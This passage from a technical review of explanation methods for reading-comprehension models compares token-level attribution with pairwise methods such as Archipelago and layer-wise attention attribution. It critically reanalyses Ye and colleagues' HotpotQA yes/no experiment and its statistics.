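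The remainders also carried over between datasets. Models did much better on remainders produced by a model with different training data than on random fragments of the same length, closing 46.6 per cent of the gap to full questions. When Longpre and colleagues applied a simplified version of the entropy training, F1 on unfamiliar datasets fell by 2.7 points on average, although the effect varied a great deal. They suggest that the remainders may hold useful signals that people cannot read. If so, a strange remainder is not always a defect. Such signals cannot explain the empty questions, which were the most common remainder on SQuAD, at 40 per cent. An empty question holds no signal, so the passage alone must have been enough to produce the answer.

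The low attribution score for "Broncos" correctly reflected the effect of deletion, since deleting the word changed almost nothing. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the case as a failure of the model, not of the method. But, as with "documentary" and "romance", a score for deleting a word does not necessarily predict what happens when another word, such as "Panthers", replaces it.

The scores were also unstable. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one low-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Scores for single words therefore may not predict the combined effect of two edits.

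In one test, recent language models reacted differently to missing words. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted words by part of speech from the prompts given to eight models. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 82.6 per cent of questions correctly with the full text, 77.0 per cent without most function words, and 38.7 per cent with only nouns, verbs and numbers left. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so many of the replies probably contained no usable yes or no. That would be closer to what Feng and colleagues wanted from a model given nonsense. However, these figures are not comparable with the 2.27 words, because the filter removes words from the passage as well as the question, regardless of their importance.

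Large cuts to a prompt can leave the output intact when they are chosen to preserve it. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples, could lose 65.3 per cent of their characters on average without changing the content of the output.

### Writing down the expected reasoning first

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) specified beforehand what a careful reader would have to do, whereas Mudrakarta et al. and Feng et al. decided after the fact whether a model's behaviour looked sensible. The paper used comparison questions, such as which of two films came out earlier, and coreference questions, which depend on knowing that two expressions, such as "Barack Obama" in one sentence and "he" in the next, refer to the same thing.

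For both kinds of question, they list three steps: interpret the question, find the matching information in the passage, and make the comparison or resolve the reference. In the comparison of *Blind Shaft* (2003) and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932), the last step is to recognize that 1932 is the smaller number. They test only the last step because it depends on the other two.

To test comparison, they took questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset and reversed the comparing word. In a question about two films, for example, changing "earlier" to "later" made the other film the right answer. To test coreference, they used Quoref, a dataset whose questions require it, and edited 100 passages by hand. Each edit added a sentence that made a new person the correct answer but left the old one in the text. A model that picks the most frequent name should not get both the original and the edited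 version right.

They trained five BERT-family models, listed from largest to smallest. All figures are F1 scores. The "unseen words" column gives scores for comparison words absent from the training data, such as "more junior" in place of "older".

| Model | Comparison, original | Comparison, reversed | Comparison, unseen words | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
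| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

Four of the five models did well on reversed comparisons, and none did well on the coreference edits. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude from the results on unseen words that even the larger models had learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparing. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the only substitute for "first" in their appendix's list of replacements is "less recently", which means the same thing and should not reverse the answer. If they scored those questions as reversals, they counted some correct answers as errors.

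They then checked whether attribution scores agreed with the edits. For comparison questions, the comparing word should score higher than the other question words, except the verbs and the things compared. For coreference questions, the linked expressions in the passage should score higher than the rest of the passage. A case counted as aligned if the model answered both the original and the edited version correctly and the expected words scored significantly higher on average. They computed the scores with Integrated Gradients and with occlusion, which masks one token at a time and records the change in the model's score for the start of the answer.

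| Model | Comparison, Integrated Gradients (%) | Comparison, occlusion (%) | Coreference, Integrated Gradients (%) | Coreference, occlusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

According to occlusion, larger models rely more on the expected words, while according to Integrated Gradients they mostly rely on them less. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients may not capture how these models work, or that it may be accurate and a strong focus on the comparing word may be a bad sign. BERT-small got 87 per cent of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right but only 28 per cent of the others, which looks more like a memorised habit than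 a comparison.

Another possible explanation is the way the scores were computed. The Integrated Gradients score for each token was the length of the token's vector of scores, which is never negative, so a word that counts strongly against the answer looks as important as one that counts strongly for it. Occlusion keeps the sign, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

The alignment score cannot show which of these explanations is right. BERT-small's 86.3 per cent on comparison is far above its F1 of 45.3 on the reversed questions, so the percentages must be shares of the cases where the model got both versions right. On coreference, that leaves BERT-small with at most about 30 of the 100 cases. This restriction also excludes the most informative cases, because when a model keeps its old answer after "earlier" becomes "later", a faithful method should have given "earlier" a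 low score on the original question. Ranking the two methods would require including those failures and checking which method's scores separate them from the successes.

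## How pairwise methods score links between words

Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same token scores for F = x₁·x₂, which needs both words, and G = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which averages them. To tell the two models apart, one has to compare their outputs with each word present and absent:

F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

For F this comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for G it comes to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. The result, called the interaction between the two words, measures how much the effect of one word depends on the other. The passage word adds 1 to F if the question word is present and nothing if it is absent, but it adds 0.5 to G either way.

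In the question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC, "original country" and "changed country" replace "present" and "absent". The four-part sum is negative for any model that gets all four versions right.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) argue in *Explaining Explanations* that a list of important features is often not enough to understand a model, and extend Integrated Gradients to pairs of features. Ye and colleagues tested three other pairwise methods on reading comprehension models: Archipelago, attention attribution, and their own variant of attention attribution.

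### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which is based on the four-part sum. The method needs only the model's outputs. It finds the words that interact, groups them, and scores each group.

In a real text, the interaction between two words depends on which other words are visible. For one pair in the 38-word Broncos example, the other 36 words can be present or blank in about 69 billion combinations. Archipelago uses only two of these, the full text and the blank text:

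strength(i, j) = ½ × [ d(i, j in the full text)² + d(i, j in the blank text)² ]

Here d is the four-part sum for words i and j. Different pairs share many of the model runs, so the Broncos example needs 1,484 runs to cover all 703 pairs. The number of runs grows with the square of the input length, and an input of 300 tokens needs about 90,000. When two strongly interacting pairs share a word, Archipelago merges them so the final groups do not overlap.

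The score of a group I is

φ(I) = f(only the words in I visible) − f(blank text)

Archipelago detects the interaction in F and gives the pair a single score of 1. It finds no interaction in G and gives each word a score of 0.5. The explanations therefore distinguish the two models, and in both cases the scores add up to the output.

The group score φ uses only two of the four outputs, so it does not measure interaction. Tsang and colleagues deliberately separated detecting interactions from scoring them. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's sentiment score by 2 on their own and by 3 together. The interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, because the words' effects overlap. Colouring the pair as positive would confuse readers, so φ instead gives it −3, the combined effect of the two words.

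Tsang and colleagues tested detection on four mathematical functions with known interactions. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Archipelago scored a perfect 1.0 on all four functions. On three of them, the five other methods either scored close to 0.5, the level of guessing, or could not run. But the team designed the functions so that the interactions would appear in the two contexts that Archipelago examines.

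They tested the group scores on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Among each method's most extreme scores, Archipelago's scores for phrases had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, compared with 0.74 for Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that Archipelago's scores are plausible to people, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model. Archipelago is still used for comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which deals with image classifiers.

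Archipelago's scoring step suits sentiment much better than reading comprehension. A sentiment model given only "very bad" still has something to classify. Tsang and colleagues want to score the phrase in isolation so that the "not" in "not very bad" doesn't affect its score. In the Broncos example, however, scoring "practice" in the question together with "practiced" in the passage means blanking the other 36 words, including "Stanford University", the answer whose score the method is trying to explain. Ye and colleagues object that such a small fraction of the input can be nonsensical, and Archipelago did poorly in all their tests.

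### Whether attention weights explain a model

Attention attribution leaves the text intact and takes its pairs from inside the transformer. In each layer, every token's vector produces three further vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The attention weight from token i to token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. Token i then receives the sum of Aᵢⱼ × vⱼ over all tokens j, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. Each layer runs several such calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own parameters. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 38 tokens produce about 208,000 weights.

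Each attention weight already belongs to a pair of tokens, so the simplest pairwise explanation would be to display the weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea on recurrent networks with a single attention layer, which are older and simpler than transformers. They compared the attention weights with gradients using a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged about 0.4 on short film reviews, but only 0.20 on questions about CNN news articles and between 0.17 and 0.30 on three sets of artificial reading questions.

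They also replaced the attention weights in trained models. For one negative film review, the original attention was mostly on "waste", but a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights are compatible with the same output, neither can be taken to show which word was responsible.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from replaced weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen replacement weights separately for each text that the model would never have computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished between *an* explanation and *the* explanation, because many sets of weights can produce the same single-number output even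 though the model used only one of them.

They therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original but with different attention weights. This worked on the classification tasks they tried, though these alternative weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did. They then passed the weights to a simpler network that reads each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. So the original weights contained information about which words matter, and the alternative weights were not equally good explanations.

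Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering out of their experiments. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train such alternative models to produce different attention on question answering. The argument from replaced weights is thus weaker for reading comprehension than for sentiment. The evidence from correlations is mixed. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two input texts, such as a question and a passage, but not on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace, however, had found weaker agreement on question answering than on film reviews.

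A large attention weight might mean little for several reasons. A token receives the weight multiplied by the value vector, so a large weight on a very small vector contributes almost nothing. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that attention often highlights commas, full stops and the marker that separates two texts. They propose that the pattern of weights can itself pass information to later parts of the model, much as the positions of selected words could in the select-predict models that Jacovi and Goldberg examined.

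Work on language models has also found that the raw weights are unreliable. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, averaged the weights over all heads and compared the result with the effect of removing parts of the context. For the model Phi-3.5-mini, the averages were a poor guide. They then learned one coefficient for each head:

score of a token = Σ over layers and heads of (coefficient of the head × its attention to the token)

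To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random parts of each of 2,000 training examples 32 times. On new examples, including questions from HotpotQA, the learned scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as LIME-like methods that need many model runs per example. For a question about the length of a field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the passage, while other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. The attention weights evidently contain usable information, but the researchers had to run removal tests to learn which heads' weights were useful.

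Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly raised the attention weights on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent in four small language models. The models became no better at using earlier context. However, they checked the size of the increase only for tokens five positions back and measured many of the effects at 40 to 90 positions, where the increase may have been smaller.

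### Attention attribution

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, treat each attention weight as an input and apply Integrated Gradients to it. The baseline is a model in which no token attends to any other. The weights then grow in proportion from zero to their actual values, and the method adds up the gradients along the way:

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

A is the grid of attention weights, F is the model's output, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its own integral. A link therefore scores highly only if its weight is not close to zero and changes in that weight affect the output. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, which takes about one second for 128 tokens on a BERT-base model.

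They write the formula for one layer, as an example. Ye and colleagues describe the method as scaling the weights of all layers at once, and they add up the results to get one score for each pair of tokens:

sᵢⱼ = Σ over layers and heads of Attr(A) for the link from i to j

One of Hao and colleagues' examples comes from MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the attention head they show, the separator marker received a lot of attention, but its links had very low attribution scores. Links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other scored highest. These links are a sensible basis for the model's answer of "contradiction".

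Most of their evidence comes from deleting attention heads. They defined a head's importance as its highest attribution score on an example, averaged over 200 examples, and deleted the least important heads first. With 10 per cent of the heads left, about 14 of 144, the model got around 60 per cent of MNLI right. With the same number left under an existing gradient-based ranking, it got around 40 per cent right, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. When other numbers of heads were deleted, the two rankings performed about equally well.

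In another test, they deleted heads within each layer. Deleting the two with the highest attribution scores reduced accuracy severely, while deleting those with the highest average attention weight reduced it less. Keeping only the top two by attribution score gave an accuracy of nearly 97 per cent. That is higher than the intact model achieved on any class in the four datasets, probably because the scores were calculated for the correct answer. Heads chosen this way favour that answer, so the 97 per cent overstates how well the model can perform with only a few heads.

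Hao and colleagues also inserted words from high-scoring links into other examples, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues had done with high-scoring question words. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence reduced the model's accuracy on MNLI examples with the answer "entailment" from 82.9 to 0.8 per cent. Hao and colleagues did not compare this with inserting random words, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to choosing words by their attribution scores.

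All of these tests used classification tasks, and the pruning tests evaluated whole heads. They support the claim that the scores identify important parts of the network, but they do not show that the score for a particular pair of words predicts the effect of editing one of them.

A link's score also differs from an interaction as defined by the four-part sum. One attention head could compute G by having an output token attend to two words with a weight of 0.5 each and add up what it receives. Attention attribution would then give each link a score of 0.5, although the words do not interact. The scores measure how much the output depends on information passing along each link, and some of that information may be unrelated to the combination of the two tokens. In the higher layers, the vector at the position of "documentary" already contains information from other tokens, so a link to that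 position is not necessarily a link to the word.

### Scaling one layer at a time

Ye and colleagues objected to scaling all the layers together. Integrated Gradients usually treats its inputs as independent, but each layer's attention weights depend on the output of the layer below. If the weights in layer 1 were halved, layer 2 would receive different vectors and compute new weights. Joint scaling instead forces layer 2 to use half of its original weights. Ye and colleagues suspected that this distorts the gradients, especially for links in the lower layers.

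Their variant, layer-wise attention attribution, scales the weights in one layer and lets the model compute all the others normally:

Attr(Aₗ) = Aₗ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂Fₗ(αAₗ)/∂Aₗ dα

Here Aₗ is the attention in layer l, and Fₗ is the model with only that layer's attention altered. The procedure repeats this for each layer and sums over heads and layers as before. With 20 steps, a 12-layer model needs 240 forward and backward passes instead of 20. According to the notes to *EvalQAExpl*, the study's code, interaction-based methods can take a long time.

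The two procedures give different scores in a constructed example where information reaches the output through one link in layer 1 and then one link in layer 2, so that F = a₁·a₂, and both weights equal 1. If both weights grow together, the calculation is the same as for x₁·x₂, so each link scores 0.5 and the scores add up to the output of 1. If each weight grows alone while the other stays at 1, each link scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the output is 1.

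The double counting increases with the number of layers. For a chain of 12 links, one in each layer, joint scaling gives each link 1/12, while layer-wise scaling gives each link 1, for a total of 12. Completeness still holds inside each layer, where the scores add up to the output lost when that layer's attention is switched off. But these losses overlap across layers, so their sum has no direct meaning.

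Because the scores need not add up to the model's output, a pair with a score of 0.3 does not account for 30 per cent of an output of 1. Scores from different questions are also harder to compare, because their total may be several times the output for one question and close to it for another. This is a concern for any test that applies a single threshold to raw scores from many questions, as Ye and colleagues did with yes/no questions.

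A ranking of the links in one input does not need a meaningful total, and layer-wise scaling can produce the better ranking. Add to the example a link b in layer 1 that carries information straight to the output token, so that F = a₁·a₂ + 0.6b, again with all weights equal to 1:

| Link | Output lost if switched off | Score, layers scaled together | Score, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (layer 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
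| a₂ (layer 2) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| b (layer 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total (output is 1.6) | | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Joint scaling ranks b first because it divides the credit for the chain between two links. Layer-wise scaling ranks a₁ and a₂ first, which matches the effect of switching off each link on its own. This could matter for HotpotQA, where a model may have to combine facts over several layers. But the example does not test Ye and colleagues' own reason for the change, because a₂ is fixed here and does not depend on a₁. The evidence for that reason comes from experiments, in which layer-wise scores predicted their model's behaviour better than jointly scaled scores on HotpotQA, but not clearly better on SQuAD.

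Other methods keep the total fixed, as relevance propagation does by design. *LIG* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients within each layer and normalises the scores so that the contributions to each token add up to 1. Such scores are easier to combine across layers, but because their total is always 1, they cannot be used to measure how much of the answer depends on a given layer.

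## Yes/no questions that compare two facts

Ye and colleagues compared the four token methods and three pairwise methods on yes/no questions from HotpotQA. These questions ask whether two people, films or plants share some property. A model can get about half of them right by guessing, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it compared the two facts. The researchers therefore edited those facts in the passage and ran the model again.

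### The procedure

The procedure starts with a hypothesis about the model that someone can check by running it. Here the hypothesis is that the model compares the two properties the question asks about. The researchers take an original example, D₀, and write realistic edits of it, D₁ to Dₖ, at least one of which has a different correct answer. They then run the model on the whole neighbourhood to get the behaviour label z:

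z = 1 if the model's answer to at least one edit differs from its answer to D₀

z = 0 if the model gives the same answer to D₀ and every edit

The question about the two documentaries has the label 0, because the model answered yes to all four versions.

Next, the researchers compute attribution scores on D₀ alone and reduce them to one number, f. Let P be the set of property words in the passage, such as the two occurrences of "documentary". For a token method, f is the total of the scores sᵢ of the property words:

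f = Σ sᵢ, over every token i in P

For a pairwise method, f is the total of the scores sᵢⱼ of every pair that includes a property word:

f = Σ sᵢⱼ, over every pair where i is in P or j is in P

The last step is to predict z = 1 if f is above a threshold and z = 0 otherwise. The idea is that changing the property words should change the answer if those words contributed a lot to it.

The label is less specific than the hypothesis, because a model gets z = 1 if any of its answers changes, even in response to the wrong edit. The published version of the paper, *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior* (2021), defends the yes/no label on the grounds that the model's behaviour fell into two groups, depending on whether the property words mattered to its answer. The label also records only whether the model's answers change, so the original answer does not have to be right.

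### Simulation accuracy and AUC

Simulation accuracy is the share of labels that f predicts correctly at the best possible threshold. Here are five invented examples, sorted by f, with a threshold of 0.3:

| Example | f | Label z | Predicted z | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | No |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

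This threshold gets four of the five right. A threshold of 0.8 or 0.5 would get three right, and 0.65 would get two. No threshold gets all five, so the simulation accuracy is 80 per cent. The baseline is 60 per cent, which is the accuracy of ignoring the scores and always predicting the more common label, 1.

AUC does not require a threshold. Pairing each of the three examples labelled 1 with each of the two labelled 0 gives six pairs. A scores above both B and E, while C and D score above E but below B. The example labelled 1 therefore has the higher score in four of the six pairs, and the AUC is 66.7 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

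### Editing the two astronauts

Ye and colleagues looked through 61 randomly chosen yes/no questions and kept 50, skipping those whose passages had no explicit property words. One skipped question asked whether Yangzhou and Jiangyan District are both coastal cities, but the passage did not mention the coast. The results therefore apply only to questions where the passage states both properties explicitly.

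One question they kept was "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" The passage describes Eyharts as a general in the French Air Force and Walter as a German physicist, and both as astronauts. The property words are "French" and "German". Putting each word in each position gives four versions of the passage:

| Eyharts | Walter | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| French (original) | German (original) | No |
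| German | German | Yes |
| French | French | No |
| German | French | No |

Only one of the three edits changes the correct answer. A model that compares nationalities should switch to yes when both men are German and otherwise keep answering no.

When the two properties are the same, the researchers supply an alternative of the same kind. For example, the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood are both American, and the question is whether they have the same nationality. Making either one English changes the right answer to no, but making both English leaves it as yes. With the documentaries, all three edits should change the answer. Some neighbourhoods therefore offer more chances than others to test whether a model responds to the property words.

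The edits can also leave other clues to nationality in place. In the astronaut passage, the names do not change, and Walter is still a "DFVLR astronaut" after the edit. DFVLR was a German aerospace research body. A model that inferred nationality from these clues would ignore the edits and get the label 0. That label would be correct, since the model did not depend on the word "German", but it would not show what the model used instead.

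The 50 neighbourhoods contain 200 versions, including the originals. The RoBERTa model had an F1 of 77.2 on HotpotQA's development questions, comparable to similar systems at the time. According to *EvalQAExpl*, the study's code release, the model was trained on the two correct paragraphs for each question, but in the experiment it received the two that the ranking model had picked.

The model's answer changed in 26 of the 50 neighbourhoods (52 per cent). In the other 24, it gave the same answer to all four versions even though the correct answer was different for at least one of them, so it got at least one version wrong despite its respectable F1.

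### Results

The table gives the results for all seven methods and two baselines. One baseline always predicts the more common label. The other uses the model's confidence in its original answer in place of f.

| Method | Scores | Simulation accuracy (%) | Correct out of 50 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise attention attribution | Pairs | 84.0 | 42 | 87.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Tokens | 72.0 | 36 | 75.2 |
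| LIME | Tokens | 72.0 | 36 | 73.6 |
| SHAP | Tokens | 72.0 | 36 | 70.5 |
| Attention attribution, layers scaled together | Pairs | 66.0 | 33 | 63.6 |
| DiffMask | Tokens | 66.0 | 33 | 60.2 |
| Archipelago | Pairs | 56.0 | 28 | 53.2 |
| Model confidence | None | 64.0 | 32 | 49.8 |
| More common label | None | 52.0 | 26 | – |

Layer-wise attention attribution, the team's own method, came first on both measures, despite using one threshold for scores whose totals vary between questions. Three token methods tied for second on accuracy, six cases behind.

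DiffMask did poorly overall, but its highlights were sometimes accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a question about two people's nationalities, DiffMask and layer-wise attention attribution both highlighted the nationalities, and the model changed its answer when the researchers edited them.

### What 50 cases can show

With so few cases, the error bars are wide. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small test sets and found that standard 95 per cent intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. For a single accuracy figure, the paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula that stays reliable in small samples. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is 71 to 92 per cent for 42 correct out of 50, and 58 to 83 per cent for 36 correct.

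These intervals overlap, but because all the methods were tested on the same 50 neighbourhoods, it is fairer to compare two methods only on the cases where they disagree. Layer-wise attention attribution got six more right than LIME. Suppose the two disagreed in only six cases, and layer-wise attention attribution was right in all of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 3 per cent, by an exact two-sided test. For a split of seven to one, which also gives a gap of six, the probability is 7 per cent. The gap is therefore significant at the conventional 5 per cent level only if every disagreement favoured layer-wise attention attribution. The same calculation applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

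Ye and colleagues tested the accuracy gaps with bootstrap resampling, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original cases. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small samples, including when two systems answer the same questions.

Another problem is that the researchers chose the thresholds on the same cases they used to measure accuracy. According to a footnote in the published paper, each method has its own threshold, set to give the best accuracy. The confidence baseline shows how much this can matter. Its AUC was 49.8, so it ranked the cases no better than guessing, but at its best threshold it still got 64 per cent right, 12 points more than always predicting the common label.

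One can work out how well purely random scores would do under this rule. Start with a threshold above every score, so that every prediction is 0 and the 24 unchanged cases are correct. Then lower the threshold past one case at a time. Each case labelled 1 adds a correct prediction, and each case labelled 0 removes one. Simulation accuracy is the highest count reached along the way. With random scores the cases come up in random order, and the chance that the count reaches at least 24 + m is

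C(50, 24 + m) / C(50, 26), for m of 2 or more

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 50. The highest count averages about 29, so random scores would have an average simulation accuracy of 58 per cent. The formula also gives the chance of matching each result in the study:

| Simulation accuracy (%) | Who scored it | Chance that random scores do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 56.0 | Archipelago | 73% |
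| 64.0 | Model confidence | 15% |
| 66.0 | DiffMask, jointly scaled attention attribution | 8% |
| 72.0 | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.8% |
| 84.0 | Layer-wise attention attribution | About 4 in a million |

The scores from LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise attention attribution almost certainly contained some information about how the model would respond to the edits. Archipelago did slightly worse than random scores would on average, and the accuracy figures for the other two methods are weak evidence that they did better than chance.

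Medical researchers have measured the same kind of inflation with real data. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) drew simulated studies from data on 44,503 people who had completed a depression questionnaire. In each study, they chose the best cut-off score and measured accuracy on the same people. This overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire detected by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 points with 1,000.

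The inflation affects the ranking less than the absolute figures, because the thresholds for all the methods were chosen in the same way. A comparison is less fair when only one method gets this advantage. For example, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which trains language models to report what information they relied on, used the best threshold on each evaluation set for a rival method, and acknowledges that this favours the rival.

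AUC is the better measure here because it avoids the threshold problem. Pairing each of the 26 changed cases with each of the 24 unchanged cases gives 624 pairs. Layer-wise attention attribution ordered about 549 of them correctly, and Integrated Gradients about 469. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent intervals for AUC are wide. By a standard approximation, they are about 78 to 98 for layer-wise attention attribution and 62 to 89 for Integrated Gradients. The lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

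A simple way to fix the threshold problem would be to choose the threshold on 49 cases, predict the remaining one, and repeat this for each of the 50. This would need no new edits or model runs. Ye and colleagues mention training a model to predict the labels as another option, but they had too few cases for it.

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021), who had also worked on the earlier study, trained a classifier on 500 examples to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They tested it on the rest of the data and repeated this with 20 random splits. On HotpotQA, the classifier was right 65.7 per cent of the time with LIME scores, 65.3 per cent with SHAP scores, and 64.7 per cent with the same features but no attribution scores. These figures are compatible with the 72 per cent that LIME and SHAP reached in the earlier study, because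 predicting whether an answer is correct differs from predicting whether an edit will change it, and the model had trained on SQuAD. But they show that the benefit of attribution scores can be small when researchers measure it on new examples.

### Whether the pairs made the difference

In the abstract of the published paper, Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise attributions are "better suited to RC than token-level attributions". There is a reasonable case for this, since separate word scores cannot represent how a comparison question combines two facts. The best method in the experiment was pairwise, and they suggest that token methods did worse because interactions between tokens matter so much in this task. A pairwise method also performed best in their other two experiments, though by smaller margins.

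Archipelago blanks out most of the text and joint scaling may distort the gradients, which could explain why the other two pairwise methods did badly. If these are faults of particular methods, it is fairest to judge the pairwise format by its best method rather than its average.

The results in the table fit at least as well with the idea that the method of calculation matters more than the format. Two of the three pairwise methods did worse than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on both measures. The three pairwise methods averaged 68.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.5 per cent for the four token methods. The two versions of attention attribution score the same links and differ only in how they scale the attention weights, but they are 18 points apart on accuracy and 24 on AUC. The best pairwise method and the best token method are 12 points apart on accuracy and 13 on AUC. This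 experiment is therefore better evidence for scaling one layer at a time than for scoring pairs.

The formula for f weakens the case for pairs further, because it adds up every link that touches a property word, regardless of what is at the other end. Consider two invented explanations of the answer about the astronauts:

| Link | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| "French" and "German" | 0.6 | 0 |
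| "French" and "both" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "German" and "both" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "French" and "Air" | 0 | 0.4 |
| "German" and "physicist" | 0 | 0.4 |
| f | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A reader would take X as a sign that the model compared the two nationalities, and Y as a sign that it processed each one only alongside the next word. The hypothesis is about this difference, but both explanations have the same f and lead to the same prediction.

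The test could nearly be run on token scores alone. If each word's score were the sum of all the links that touch it, adding up the scores of the property words would give f, except that links between two property words would count twice. In explanation X, "French" and "German" would each score 0.7, for a total of 1.4, and subtracting the 0.6 link between them would give an f of 0.8. In explanation Y, no link joins the two property words, so the total would already be 0.8. Layer-wise attention attribution might therefore have done about as well if it had produced only token scores.

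The experiment tests each attribution method together with a formula that sums its scores over the property words. Comparing token and pairwise methods requires some common number, and a sum is an obvious choice, but both published formulas add positive and negative scores, which can cancel out. For the astronauts, the original answer is no. "French" supports it, while "German" may count against it, since a second German would make the answer yes. If their scores were +0.5 and −0.4, f would be only 0.1 and the test would predict no change, even though replacing "French" with "German" ought to change the answer. Summing the scores without their signs might produce a different ranking. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that another rule might produce better predictions from DiffMask.

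A test of the pairwise format would have to use the information about which words are linked. For example, f could include only the links between the two properties, or only those between a property and the question. Comparing its predictions with those from the same method's token totals would show whether this information improves the predictions.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, came closer to such a test by comparing tokens with pairs within the same family of calculation. They used two tasks that, like RC, involve two texts: checking a claim against evidence (the FEVER dataset) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). For each explanation method, they trained a second model to predict the first model's answers, with the most important tokens or pairs marked in the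 input, and measured how much the marks improved the second model's F1. Both formats marked the same number of tokens, but the marks for pairs also showed which tokens belonged together.

With two datasets, two models and two ways of marking the input, there are eight comparisons for each kind of calculation:

| Token method | Matching pairwise method | Comparisons where pairs helped more |
|---|---|---|
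| Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise attention attribution | 4 of 8 |
| Attention weights | Attention weights between pairs | 5 of 8 |
| Shapley values | Shapley values for pairs | 0 of 8 |

Layer-wise attention attribution outperformed Integrated Gradients in all four comparisons on FEVER but did worse in all four on SNLI. In one FEVER comparison, pairs improved the second model's F1 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 for tokens. In one SNLI comparison, pairs improved it by 1.7 points, compared with 3.7 for tokens.

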